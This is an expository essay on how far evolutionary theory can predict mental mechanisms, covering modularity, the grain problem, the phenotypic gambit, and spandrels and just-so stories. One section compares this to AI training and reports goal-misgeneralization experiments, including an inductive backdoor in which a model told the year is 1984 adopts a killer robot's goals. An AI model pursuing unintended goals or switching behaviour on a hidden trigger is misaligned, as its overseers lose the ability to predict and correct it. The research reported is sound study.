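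One objection is that teaching and practice can also create functional organisation. Reading, for example, is far too recent for selection to have designed it. Nettle and Scott-Phillips reply that reading depends on older mechanisms for vision and language, which selection did shape. Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, argue more radically that explaining the mind through adaptations and computations is fundamentally incompatible with taking its development seriously.

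Even if the reply about reading is correct, it may not support the third premise. A history of selection may be necessary for people to read, but a researcher can know this without knowing how they read. Harvey likewise needed no theory of the heart's origin to discover what it does. Nettle and Scott-Phillips accept that psychologists need not always discuss evolution, and they compare evolutionary theory to quantum mechanics, since every psychological theory must be consistent with both. But they think evolution bears on psychology much more directly, because asking what problem a mechanism solves soon leads to questions about survival and reproduction. That is a good reason to consult evolutionary theory, but it does not show that any particular solution needs any particular feature.

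### The dispute over modules

Most of the alternatives that Nettle and Scott-Phillips examine differ from evolutionary psychology mainly over how specialised mental mechanisms are. Researchers have often argued about this in terms of "modules", a word the philosopher Jerry Fodor made popular in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). For Fodor, the essential property of a module is encapsulation, which means it cannot use everything the person knows. Shepard's monsters illustrate this, because they still look different in size to someone who knows they are the same. Fodor thought that perception was modular in this sense but reasoning was not, since any belief might be relevant to any other. Evolutionary psychologists later proposed that the mind consists mostly or entirely of modules, an idea called massive modularity.

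Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the roughly forty-year-old dispute over modularity confuses two levels of description. One is the intentional level, where a person sees, believes and decides. The other is the functional level, which covers Marr's first two levels and contains only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. In their view, Fodor's encapsulation makes sense only at the intentional level, because it means that the person cannot access certain information. At the functional level no mechanism has access to everything, so all are equally encapsulated. Evolutionary psychologists work at this level and use "module" to mean a mechanism with a particular function. Pietraszewski and Wertz consider massive modularity in this sense "boringly axiomatic", since natural selection implies that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and noise, and they recommend giving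 up the word "module".

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that they rely on false premises and gloss over real empirical disagreements. He says not all the evolutionary psychologists they cite define functional specialisation as they do. He also mentions another reading of Fodor, on which reasoning challenges the idea that a purely functional account of the mind could ever be complete. If that reading is correct, Fodor did not simply choose a different level of description.

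Egeland is right that a factual question remains. Even if no mechanism has access to all of a person's information, one may use far more of it than another, and experiments can investigate how much. Fodor assumed that the mind has many functionally distinct parts and deliberately kept the word "module" for a stronger claim, so he already accepted the weaker claim that Pietraszewski and Wertz defend. The weaker claim also gives the third premise very little support. If every evolved function counts as a module, then so does a single evolved general-purpose learning mechanism, and the claim no longer predicts specialised mechanisms for recognising kin or detecting cheats.

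## How finely to divide adaptive problems and training objectives

Whether a mental mechanism counts as specialised depends on what counts as one problem. In *Domains, brains, and evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson define the domain of a mechanism as an adaptive problem or "a set of suitably related adaptive problems". By this definition, a mechanism for choosing mates is specialised if choosing a mate is one problem, but fairly general if judging a partner's health and commitment are separate problems.

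The same uncertainty affects the first premise, that the adaptive problem existed as described. Human ancestors certainly chose mates, but researchers can describe this adaptive problem in several ways, which may lead to different predictions.

### The grain problem

Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths named this difficulty the grain problem in a 1999 book on the philosophy of biology. The grain of a description is how finely it divides things. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* that the difficulty arises because adaptive problems contain smaller ones. Choosing a mate includes finding someone with good reproductive prospects, which includes judging age, health and status. Predicting what other people will do includes working out what they can see, which includes noticing their eyes and following their gaze.

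Here are three descriptions of mate choice, with the mechanism that each would most naturally lead a researcher to expect:

| Description of the problem | Expected mechanism |
|---|---|
| Choose the best available mate | One overall judgement of attractiveness, in which a strength can make up for a weakness |
| Judge health, judge commitment and avoid close kin | Three separate judgements, each with its own cues |
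| As above, but with health divided into infection, injury and age | Separate responses to signs of infection, injury and age |

If people form one overall judgement of a potential mate, an exceptionally healthy brother might seem a better choice than an ordinary stranger. If they have a separate mechanism for avoiding kin, his health should make no difference.

The argument against forward inference then runs as follows:

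1. A researcher predicts a mechanism from a description of an adaptive problem.
2. Different descriptions of the same problem lead to different predictions.
3. Natural selection does not favour one description over another, because it depends only on how many descendants people leave, and that number reflects health, commitment and kinship together.
4. The prediction therefore depends partly on which description the researcher happens to choose.

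The second step does not hold for every feature. All three descriptions imply that people should respond to some signs of health, so a researcher can safely predict that they do. But this is a modest prediction, and most people would have made it without knowing anything about evolution.

The third step also has an exception. Suppose some ancestors judged health better than others did but were no better at judging commitment, and their children inherited the difference. Selection could then have improved the judgement of health separately, and the separation would be a fact about the past rather than a researcher's choice. But this depends on how ancestral minds varied, which nobody can work out from a description of the problems those minds faced.

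A prediction can depend heavily on how the adaptive problem is described. Silverman and Eals assumed that hunting and gathering posed different spatial problems, and predicted that women would remember the locations of objects better than men. The prediction succeeded, but the assumption may be wrong. Sterelny (1995) questions it, since hunting may have been a mixture of trapping small animals and scavenging from the carcasses of large ones. A trapper has to remember where the traps are, much as a gatherer has to remember where the plants grow. If both were solving the same spatial problem, there is no obvious reason to expect a difference between the sexes.

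### Problems whose solutions conflict

One reply is that two problems are separate when a good solution to one is a bad solution to the other, however anyone chooses to describe them. Cosmides and Tooby point out that a woman who chose a mate by the same taste preferences she used for food "would choose a very strange mate indeed". The anthropologist Donald Symons compares the mind to the body, where no single organ could pump blood, digest food and nourish an embryo. Kinship is a more precise example, since selection favours helping close relatives but not mating with them.

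The philosopher David Buller objects, in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, that this argument confuses the behaviour that solves a problem with the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He imagines a girl who learns by imitating others. She watches her parents choose plump, juicy peaches and does the same. When she later looks for a mate, she imitates how other women choose men rather than applying her standards for peaches, so the same mechanism produces different solutions to the two problems.

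The same is true within mate choice. Suppose Adam scores 9 out of 10 for health and 2 for commitment, while Ben scores 5 and 8. If only health matters in a brief affair, Adam is the better choice by 9 to 5. If health and commitment matter equally in a long partnership, Ben is better by an average of 6.5 to 5.5. No fixed ranking of the two men can be right for both purposes. A woman could handle this with two mechanisms, or with one that gives commitment more weight when she wants a long partnership. The conflict shows that her choice needs to depend on the kind of relationship, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms she needs.

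The test can also divide problems indefinitely. Softness suggests that a peach is ripe but that a fish is spoiled, yet few people would conclude that choosing fruit and choosing fish are separate adaptive problems. To decide where to stop dividing, a researcher would need to know how much harm a shared mechanism did and how many resources it would have taken to build and run a separate one. Nobody has measured either for ancestral humans.

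### Finding the mechanism first

Another reply is that experiments can settle how finely to divide problems. Sterelny and Griffiths themselves suggest that mate choice is a single domain if a single device guides everything people do in choosing mates. But in their view, the device would explain why people think of mate choice as one problem, rather than the problem explaining the device.

This looks circular, because a researcher would use the mechanism to identify the problem and then use the problem to explain the mechanism. Atkinson and Wheeler conclude that an evolutionary explanation need not meet what they call the independence criterion, which requires researchers to specify the problem without relying on the trait they want to explain. They seem to be right about explanation. Someone who finds a key can work out what sort of lock it fits, and the lock still explains the key's shape.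 But nobody could have predicted the key's shape from a lock they knew only through the key. Identifying problems from mechanisms is backward inference, and it cannot support a prediction about a mechanism that nobody has observed.

Even finding the mechanism may not settle how finely to divide the adaptive problem, because mechanisms also have parts within parts. Atkinson and Wheeler quote the biologist Richard Lewontin, who asked in 1978 whether the unit of evolution is the leg, the foot, a toe or a single bone of the toe. Wheeler (2009), in *Evolutionary Models In Psychology*, asks the same about vision, where researchers could treat either the large pathways through the brain or about 30 smaller areas as the devices that evolved. Researchers could choose between these if they knew the adaptive problem, but they were studying the device to identify that problem.

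The difficulty also makes the dispute over modules harder to resolve. Atkinson and Wheeler (2004), in *The grain of domains*, conclude that there is no principled way to separate specialised features of the mind from general ones, because whether a feature counts as specialised depends on how finely we divide adaptive problems.

### Problems that keep changing

Sterelny and Griffiths also doubt that people have many such devices. In social life, one person's solution creates a problem for others. If people become better at spotting cheats, cheats who are harder to spot will have an advantage, and people will face a new problem. Sterelny and Griffiths argue that selection had no stable social problem to solve, and that researchers who try to describe the problem first and then look for its solution will have difficulty.

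The tricks that cheats use may change in a few generations, but a cheat always takes a benefit without giving what is due in return. A mechanism that responded to this would have remained useful as the tricks changed. Coarse descriptions of social problems are therefore likely to be more reliable than fine ones, though they also predict less about how the mechanism works.

### Working at several grains at once

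Atkinson and Wheeler believe that evolutionary psychologists can do their work despite the grain problem. They recommend that researchers study each ability at several grains instead of looking for the one correct grain. Some researchers would reason from problems to mechanisms and others from mechanisms to problems, and each group would correct the other. In a good account, the descriptions at different grains would fit together.

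They apply this to a dispute about how people reason about what they may, must or must not do. The psychologist Denise Cummins proposes one evolved system for all such reasoning. In her view, it evolved because our ancestors competed for rank, and those who understood permissions and obligations could form alliances and avoid punishment. Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby propose two systems, one for exchanges of benefits and another for precautions against danger. Atkinson and Wheeler suggest that both sides could be right if Cummins's system has parts that resemble the other two.

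This is possible, but the two accounts still make different claims about people. Cummins expects a person's rank to affect such reasoning, whereas the theory of social exchange doesn't predict this. She also thinks all reasoning about rules of this kind is social. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby think some of it is about precautions that concern nobody else, such as wearing rubber gloves to clear up spilt blood. Atkinson and Wheeler accept that only evidence can decide this last point. Experiments can therefore help to settle how finely to divide the problem, at least where researchers have said in advance what each description predicts.

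The system for precautions has a less encouraging history. Cosmides first explained people's success in reasoning about certain rules by the need to detect cheats. In 1990 Ken Manktelow and David Over showed that people also reason well about precautions, which involve no exchange and therefore no cheats. They started from the assumption that people have some basic ability to reason about what to do, rather than from an adaptive problem. Cosmides, Tooby and Fiddick then added avoiding hazards as a second adaptive problem. The result that led them to divide the problem in two cannot also count as a successful prediction from the division, though their revised theory may well be true and has other consequences that they could test.

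Tooby and Cosmides's own standards require researchers to compare grains. To show that a trait is an adaptation to a certain problem, Cosmides and Tooby say, researchers must rule out that it is a by-product of a mechanism for "some more inclusive class of adaptive problem". This is a sensible requirement, and a researcher can meet it without circularity by:

- writing down several descriptions of the problem before the test
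- deriving a prediction from each
- finding a case in which the predictions differ
- using the description that succeeds to predict something new.

Until someone runs the test, however, forward inference provides only a list of possible mechanisms. Suppose, as before, that each of the first three premises has an 80% chance of being true, but that the 80% for the first premise covers only whether ancestors faced the problem at all. If two equally plausible descriptions of the problem lead to different predictions, the chance of having chosen the right one is 50%, and the chance that all three premises are true falls from about 51% to about 26%.

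### Goals that earn the same reward

A similar difficulty arises when people try to infer an AI system's goal from its training objective. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues. They trained agents, which are AI systems that choose actions, to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

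An agent whose goal was to get the coin and an agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level would have behaved identically in these levels and earned the same reward. To tell the two goals apart, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

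CoinRun differs from mate choice in that the coin and the end of the level merely happened to be in the same place, whereas judging health is part of choosing a mate. Another of the group's games is closer to the grain problem. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the experimenters provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they did not need. Someone who described the task only as "open chests" would not have expected this, but might have after dividing it into collecting keys and opening chests.

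Researchers have since found similar effects in language models. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Its training examples fitted "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the 19th century" equally well.

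Another experiment by Betley and colleagues concerned goals more directly. In the film *The Terminator*, set in 1984, a robot tries to kill the heroine, and in the sequel a robot of the same kind protects her son. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched the protector's. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead. The training had rewarded both "pursue these benevolent goals" and "act as this character would", which led to different behavior only when the year changed. The researchers designed this training to produce a surprising result, and it was far narrower than a commercial chatbot's training, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. It is also unclear whether a model playing a character represents the goal internally, as the stricter definition of "goal" requires.

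Developers can deal with the problem more easily than evolutionary psychologists, because they can change the training and run it again. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often if it was randomly placed in even a small percentage of the training levels. In those levels the two goals conflicted, and only an agent that went to the coin could reliably get the reward.

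But developers can create such conflicts only between goals that they have thought of. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go to the end", but not from "get the round yellow thing". Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents tended to go to the gem. The reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the experimenters learned which the agents favoured only by testing it.

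## Predicting behaviour without the mechanism

Some biologists predict what animals will do without trying to identify the mechanism that evolved. They list an animal's options, work out how each would affect its fitness, and expect to observe the best one. This method assumes that researchers can predict behaviour from fitness payoffs without knowing the behaviour's genetics or the mechanism that produces it. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour, as distinct from its genes.

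Researchers who predict behaviour without the mechanism ignore how animals inherit a behaviour, how they make decisions and what their ancestors were like, hoping that none of this changes the result. The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith describes this as a calculated risk in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior*. People who forecast an AI model's behaviour from its reward alone take a similar risk.

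The gambit can fail even when the payoffs are correct. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are fitter than people with two copies or none. But selection cannot produce a population in which everyone has one copy, because when two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and a quarter inherit none.

### How many sons a wasp should have

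Many species produce about as many sons as daughters, although a few males could fertilise all the females. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, he argued that individuals of the rarer sex have higher fitness. Every child has one father and one mother, so in a population of 100 females and 50 males, the average male has twice as many children as the average female. Parents who have more sons will then have more grandchildren, so sons will become more common until the advantage disappears.

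In 1967 William Hamilton pointed out that this argument depends on sons competing for mates across the whole population. In some small parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same isolated patch. Their offspring mate there when they emerge, and only the mated daughters fly away. A mother's extra sons therefore compete largely with their own brothers.

Suppose that two mothers share a patch and lay 20 eggs each. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, because both will pass on her genes. If her neighbour has 5 sons and 15 daughters, her own options include these:

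| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 7 | 13 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Her best response is also to have 5 sons, or 25% of her eggs. Once every mother does this, none can do better by changing.

The same reasoning works for any number of mothers, n. Let one mother's share of sons be x, and let every other mother's share be s. If all the mothers lay the same number of eggs, her success per egg is

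(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)] / [x + (n − 1)s]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons by the number of females per male in the patch. At the stable share, a mother who moves slightly away from what the others do gains nothing, so the slope of this expression with respect to x is zero when x = s. This gives 1 − 2s − 1/n = 0, and therefore

s = (n − 1)/2n

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers and 40% for five, and it approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

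In several species of wasp, lone mothers have mostly daughters, and the share of sons rises as more mothers lay eggs in the same place, broadly as Hamilton predicted. His prediction was much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that wasps will care about mating in some way, because his model gives a specific share of sons for each number of mothers.

Genetics matters a little even here. When brothers mate with sisters, a mother wasp becomes more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. Including this in the model lowers the prediction for two mothers from 25% to about 21%.

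The wasps' method of determining sex matters much more. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. In mammals, sex depends on which sperm fertilises the egg, so a mother facing the same payoffs might have no way to respond to them. A researcher who looked only at the payoffs would not know this.

### The naked mole-rat

Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, predicted an animal's way of life. Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, meaning they live in colonies where a queen breeds and sterile workers help her. Hamilton had explained this partly by the unusually close relatedness of sisters in ants, bees and wasps. Alexander thought biologists were giving relatedness too much weight. According to *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* (Gadagkar, 2021), Alexander argued in 1974 that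 a species' living conditions mattered greatly, especially whether parents in a protected nest could turn their offspring into workers.

His critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, yet biologists knew of no eusocial ones. The biologist Stanton Braude describes what happened next in the National Center for Science Education's *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997). Alexander asked himself what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved, and reasoned roughly as follows:

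- Primitive termites nest inside logs, which are safe, can be enlarged and provide food. The vertebrate's nest should have the same advantages.
- Few logs could hold a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal should live underground. It is probably a rodent, since many rodents nest there.
- It should eat large roots and tubers. Small, scattered food would favour animals that live alone.
- Plants store water and nutrients in large tubers where wet and dry seasons alternate, so the animal should live in the tropics. The soil should be hard clay, which keeps out digging predators. Both conditions suggest the open woodland or scrub of Africa.
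- Its main predator should be something like a snake, which can enter the burrow but which one or a few defenders can stop.

Alexander described this animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At Northern Arizona University, the mammal specialist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the species' ecology and physiology, but nobody knew how its colonies were organised. In *Eusociality in a Mammal* (1981), Jarvis reported that only one female bred in a colony of 40 she had collected. The others formed two or three groups that differed in size and in the work they did.

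Alexander predicted the colony's social system before biologists discovered it. But the match on his twelve points does not amount to twelve successful predictions, because biologists already knew where the naked mole-rat lived and what it ate, which is how Vaughan could recognise it. Several of the points also follow from one another. For example, an animal that needs large tubers will live where they grow.

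Braude compares the case to the discovery of Neptune, but two astronomers had inferred from the orbit of Uranus that Neptune must exist. Alexander inferred only what a eusocial vertebrate would be like, so if nobody had found one, he could have concluded that none had evolved. The conditions he listed also don't guarantee eusociality, and may not all be necessary for it. Some related mole-rats live underground and eat tubers but are solitary, while the Damaraland mole-rat, which many biologists also class as eusocial, lives in sandy soil.

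Braude was not impartial either. He wrote about twenty years after the lectures, to answer creationists who claimed that evolutionary theory makes no predictions, and he had earned his doctorate at Alexander's university. Still, Alexander's prediction did not rely on knowing how a queen keeps other females from breeding. He could infer a social system from living conditions because eusociality had evolved many times in insects, which gave him cases to learn from.

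### Applying the method to people

Human behavioural ecologists have applied the same method to people since the 1970s. Most of the early ones were anthropologists studying how hunter-gatherers found food. In *Human Behavioral Ecology* (2013), Nettle, Gibson and colleagues found 369 such papers published in 17 journals between 2000 and 2011. About 65% of the papers concerned reproduction.

A typical model of marriage in societies where men may have several wives assumes that a woman marries the man who can offer her the largest share of resources. If one man has 60 cattle and another has 20, the richer man's third wife would have a share of 20, the same as the poorer man's only wife. The number of wives should therefore be proportional to a man's wealth. This prediction does not depend on how women decide, whether by calculating, following their feelings or taking their parents' advice.

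Custom can also produce useful behaviour. Pregnant and breastfeeding women in Fiji observe taboos on certain foods. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that these taboos reduce the risk of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Women learn the taboos from other people, but Nettle and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the conclusion that the taboos are useful, or the evidence needed to test it.

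Researchers can also compare the same people under different conditions. In a part of rural Ethiopia, the government replaced family inheritance of land with redistribution. Gibson and a colleague found that siblings competed for success in marriage and reproduction only where land passed down through the family. This fits the theory, but an economist might have expected it without knowing about inclusive fitness. Nettle and colleagues acknowledge that many social scientists already assume people make the best choices they can in their circumstances. A successful prediction of this kind supports the claim that people respond sensibly to incentives, but it may do little to support an evolutionary explanation.

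Behavioural ecologists do more than evolutionary psychologists to test what a behaviour achieves. Smith's example is food sharing among hunter-gatherers. People might share meat to be repaid later, to gain sexual partners, to help relatives, or because hungry neighbours would take it anyway. Behavioural ecologists choose between these explanations by measuring who gives what to whom. Smith points out that evolutionary psychologists who study exchange have simply assumed that repayment was the reason. This bears on the first premise, that the adaptive problem existed as described.

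### The objection that selection shapes mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby think this approach is wrong to look for order in behaviour, since selection shapes mechanisms and not behaviour itself. Behaviour depends exactly on those mechanisms but only approximately matches what would maximise fitness.

Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, expect behaviour to closely match what would maximise fitness in situations that were common over a long period and had large effects on fitness, and to match it poorly in situations that were rare and unimportant. Since many modern situations are new, they want researchers to judge how well a mechanism is designed for past conditions, not whether the behaviour it produces is optimal now. Donald Symons made a similar point when he argued that men would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks if they wanted above all to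 maximise their fitness.

Cosmides and Tooby also object that when two individuals' interests conflict, no outcome can be best for both. The objection applies to researchers who expect everyone to end up with the highest possible fitness, but not to Hamilton's model. He predicted the mothers' best responses to each other, which leave both worse off than cooperation would. Two wasps who each had a single son would both score 38 instead of 30, but if one of them then had 5 sons, she would score about 43, so the arrangement would not last.

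Smith, Borgerhoff Mulder and Hill (2001), in *Controversies in the evolutionary social sciences*, see the two approaches as largely complementary, despite substantial differences in theory and method. Behavioural ecologists expect humans to be well adapted to most modern conditions, because people can change their behaviour much faster than selection can change their genes.

Nettle and colleagues reply more directly that the gambit is only a way to start an inquiry. A researcher needs a model of optimal behaviour to discover that an animal behaves suboptimally. If behaviour fits the model, the researcher can explain its function without knowing the mechanism. The mechanism becomes important when behaviour departs systematically from the model.

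Animals tend to avoid a food source that provides varying amounts, but prefer one with varying delays. The usual theory of optimal foraging does not predict this. In a study of foraging, Alejandro Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson could explain it by adding Weber's law, on which animals perceive quantities on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, an even chance of 2 or 6 seems equivalent to about 3.5, which is less than a certain 4. The animal therefore avoids the gamble when it involves amounts of food, because less food is worse, and prefers it when it involves delays, because less waiting is better.

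This defence is reasonable so long as researchers have separate evidence for each limit they add, as psychologists already had for Weber's law.

### Where the two approaches disagree

The wasps suit the phenotypic gambit unusually well. Their options lie on a single scale, from no sons to all sons, and researchers can calculate the payoffs from observable facts such as who mates where. Mothers can control the sex of their eggs and detect signs of other females. Mistakes immediately reduce the number of grandchildren. Most importantly, the wasps still face the problem they faced as their behaviour evolved, so researchers don't need to reconstruct a past way of life to establish the first premise.

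Under such conditions, a researcher would make much the same predictions from payoffs as from a mechanism. The predictions diverge when the mechanism relies on a cue that no longer leads to the outcome it once did. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this takes them to the sea, but on a beach with street lamps it can take them inland. Someone who knew only the payoffs would predict that they go to the sea even on the lit beach, and would need to know the mechanism to predict that they go towards the lamps.

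Contraception also separates cue from outcome. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for their children would leave descendants whether or not they wanted a large family. Reliable contraception lets people have sex without having children. A researcher who looked only at reproductive payoffs would expect well-off couples to use it sparingly, since they could afford to raise many children. Someone who thought people evolved desires for sex, status and the welfare of their existing children would have no reason to expect this.

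Behavioural ecologists have tried to find an advantage in the small families of rich countries. Children from large families tend to do less well at school and in later life, so parents may be having fewer children so that each does better. Because more children now survive, a couple with few children may also be about as likely as before to have at least one grandchild. But fitness depends on how many descendants people leave. In 2012 Anna Goodman and her colleagues found that low fertility improved descendants' social and economic position but reduced long-term fitness. Nettle and colleagues concede that people in affluent societies could have many more grandchildren and great-grandchildren than they do, and that any explanation must involve some kind of maladaptation or mismatch with past conditions.

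The evolutionary psychologists' objection is right on this question, but it does not give them a successful prediction. Birth rates in much of Europe fell substantially before the contraceptive pill existed, so many couples must already have wanted fewer children. To explain why, researchers would need to identify the misfiring mechanism and what it responds to, because "mismatch" alone would fit a fall to four children per woman as well as a fall to one.

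## By-products, spandrels and just-so stories

Critics often use the term "just-so story" for an evolutionary explanation that would fit any outcome. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), fanciful children's tales about things like how the leopard got its spots. Gould applied it to evolutionary biology in 1978, complaining, as Costello and colleagues report, that "virtuosity in invention" had replaced testability. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued that biologists credit natural selection with far too much. Their argument bears mainly on the second premise, that selection could and did respond to the adaptive problem.

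### The arches of San Marco

The great dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space under the dome, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man pours water from a pitcher into the narrow space at his feet. According to Gould and Lewontin, a dome on round arches leaves such spaces whether or not anyone wants to decorate them. A visitor might still think the architect made them to hold the mosaics, because the mosaics fit so well.

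Gould and Lewontin accuse biologists of making the visitor's mistake. In their account, biologists divide an animal into separate traits and explain each one as the best design for some purpose. If a trait is plainly not the best design, biologists call it a compromise that makes the whole animal as good as possible. They compare these biologists to Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

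One of their examples is *Tyrannosaurus*, whose front legs were too short to reach its mouth. A museum label suggested that the animal used them to help itself up from the ground. Even if it did, this would not explain why the legs became so small. They may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of the head and hind legs.

In the interview *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould said that he and Lewontin were criticizing the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. They still regarded selection as the most important cause of evolution.

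### Replacing one story with another

Gould and Lewontin complain that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists simply look for another. Their main example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. They attacked both much less after the eggs were laid. Barash reasoned that a male needs to guard against rivals before the eggs appear because that is the only time a rival could father the young he raises.

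But the males had seen the model before, and may have learned that it was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing the model to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate at any stage. They suggested that females are scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would struggle to replace her. They also presumed that any careful study would give results consistent with evolutionary theory, which led Gould and Lewontin to question the value of a theory that cannot fail.

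Forward inference makes it harder to rescue a failed explanation in this way, but it would not have fixed the other fault in Barash's study. If he had written down his prediction beforehand, it would have succeeded, but the males' familiarity with the model would have explained the result just as well. An untested rival explanation weakens the fourth premise whether the researcher reasons forward or backward.

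Some adaptive stories fail quickly. Gould and Lewontin retell an anecdote from Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told him to start from the purpose of the ridges on the fingers, and proposed that the ridges protect the delicate sweat-gland openings between them. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges. Spencer's idea was easy to refute because it implied something definite about anatomy.

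### Alternatives to adaptation

Gould and Lewontin list several other ways in which a trait can arise:

- Chance can make a gene common or eliminate it, even against selection. Biologists call this genetic drift.
- A trait may be a by-product of selection for something else. Some mites, flies and beetles breed while still larvae, apparently because selection favoured fast breeding on food that does not last. Their juvenile bodies are a by-product of this early breeding.
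- Development may rule out some designs. Changes to an early embryo tend to disrupt everything that follows, so selection has difficulty altering basic body plans.
- An existing trait may acquire a new use. Many clams have chevron patterns that no animal can see, because the clams live buried in sediment. In one species, similar patterns form translucent windows in the shell, with algae living underneath.

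By-products and new uses are mainly a problem for backward inference. A researcher who starts with a trait may invent a purpose for something that never had one, or mistake its present use for its original one. Starting with an adaptive problem carries the risk of predicting a solution that never evolved. Drift and developmental constraints can prevent a solution from evolving, so they are the more serious objections to forward inference.

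The mathematics of drift gives some idea of how serious. If a new mutation gives its bearers an advantage of s, the chance that it will ever become established is only about 2s. For an advantage of 1%, that is 2%, because the few early bearers may die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons. But the same mutation may arise more than once. If it arises 100 times, the chance that it becomes established at least once is

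1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Drift is thus a major obstacle when a solution needs a rare mutation, but less so when the mutation is common. Immunity to murder often spread in the simulation by Lewis and colleagues, but 1% of the population had the mutation at the start, which removed much of this obstacle.

Drift also depends on population size, N. Gould and Lewontin explain that populations often end up with the worse version of a gene when N × s is about 1 or less, where s is the advantage of the better version. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of 1% gives 100, so selection should prevail, but an advantage of 0.01% gives 1, which is low enough for the worse version to often win. Where many genes influence a trait, as they do for most behaviour, selection on each gene may be this weak.

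In another of their examples, the land snail *Cerion* almost always develops a white, thick, squat shell on rocky, windy coasts in the West Indies. The shell can become white in two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. A researcher who understood the demands of such a coast might still predict the kind of shell, but not which of the 12 developmental routes a population had taken.

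### Williams's test, applied to nipples and chins

George Williams had already complained in 1966 that biologists claimed adaptation too freely. He gave the example of a fox that walks repeatedly through deep snow to a henhouse. Its paws flatten a path, which makes later trips easier and may even help it survive. But the paws show no sign of design for packing snow, so this benefit does not make them an adaptation for packing snow. Williams wanted evidence of special design, a fit too good to be accidental, before anyone called a trait an adaptation.

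Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation*, apply similar standards to the mind. They count complexity, efficiency and universality among the signs of an adaptation. However, universality alone is weak evidence, since nipples develop reliably in nearly all men but do not feed infants.

The usual explanation for male nipples is that human embryos begin to form nipples before sex hormones make male and female bodies differ. Women's nipples are an adaptation for feeding infants, and men's are a by-product linked to that adaptation by the development both sexes share. But this shared development did not make male nipples inevitable, because in male mice hormones destroy the tissue before nipples can form. Men probably still have nipples because they do too little harm for selection to have removed them.

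Variability, another possible test for by-products, can mislead when used alone. Gould and Lewontin describe work on shells by the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who took unusually high variability as one sign that a pattern had no function. In 2018 Ashleigh Kelly and her colleagues tested this idea on human nipples and found that women's varied more in size than men's. Variability alone would therefore suggest that women's nipples are the by-product, when in fact men's are.

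The chin is a harder case. Gould and Lewontin doubt that it is a single trait, and describe it as the result of two regions of the lower jaw growing in relation to each other. Others have proposed that it strengthens the jaw for chewing or attracts mates. No other living primate has a chin like ours, so biologists cannot check any of these ideas against a range of related species. Explanations of many mental abilities that interest psychologists are hard to test for the same reason.

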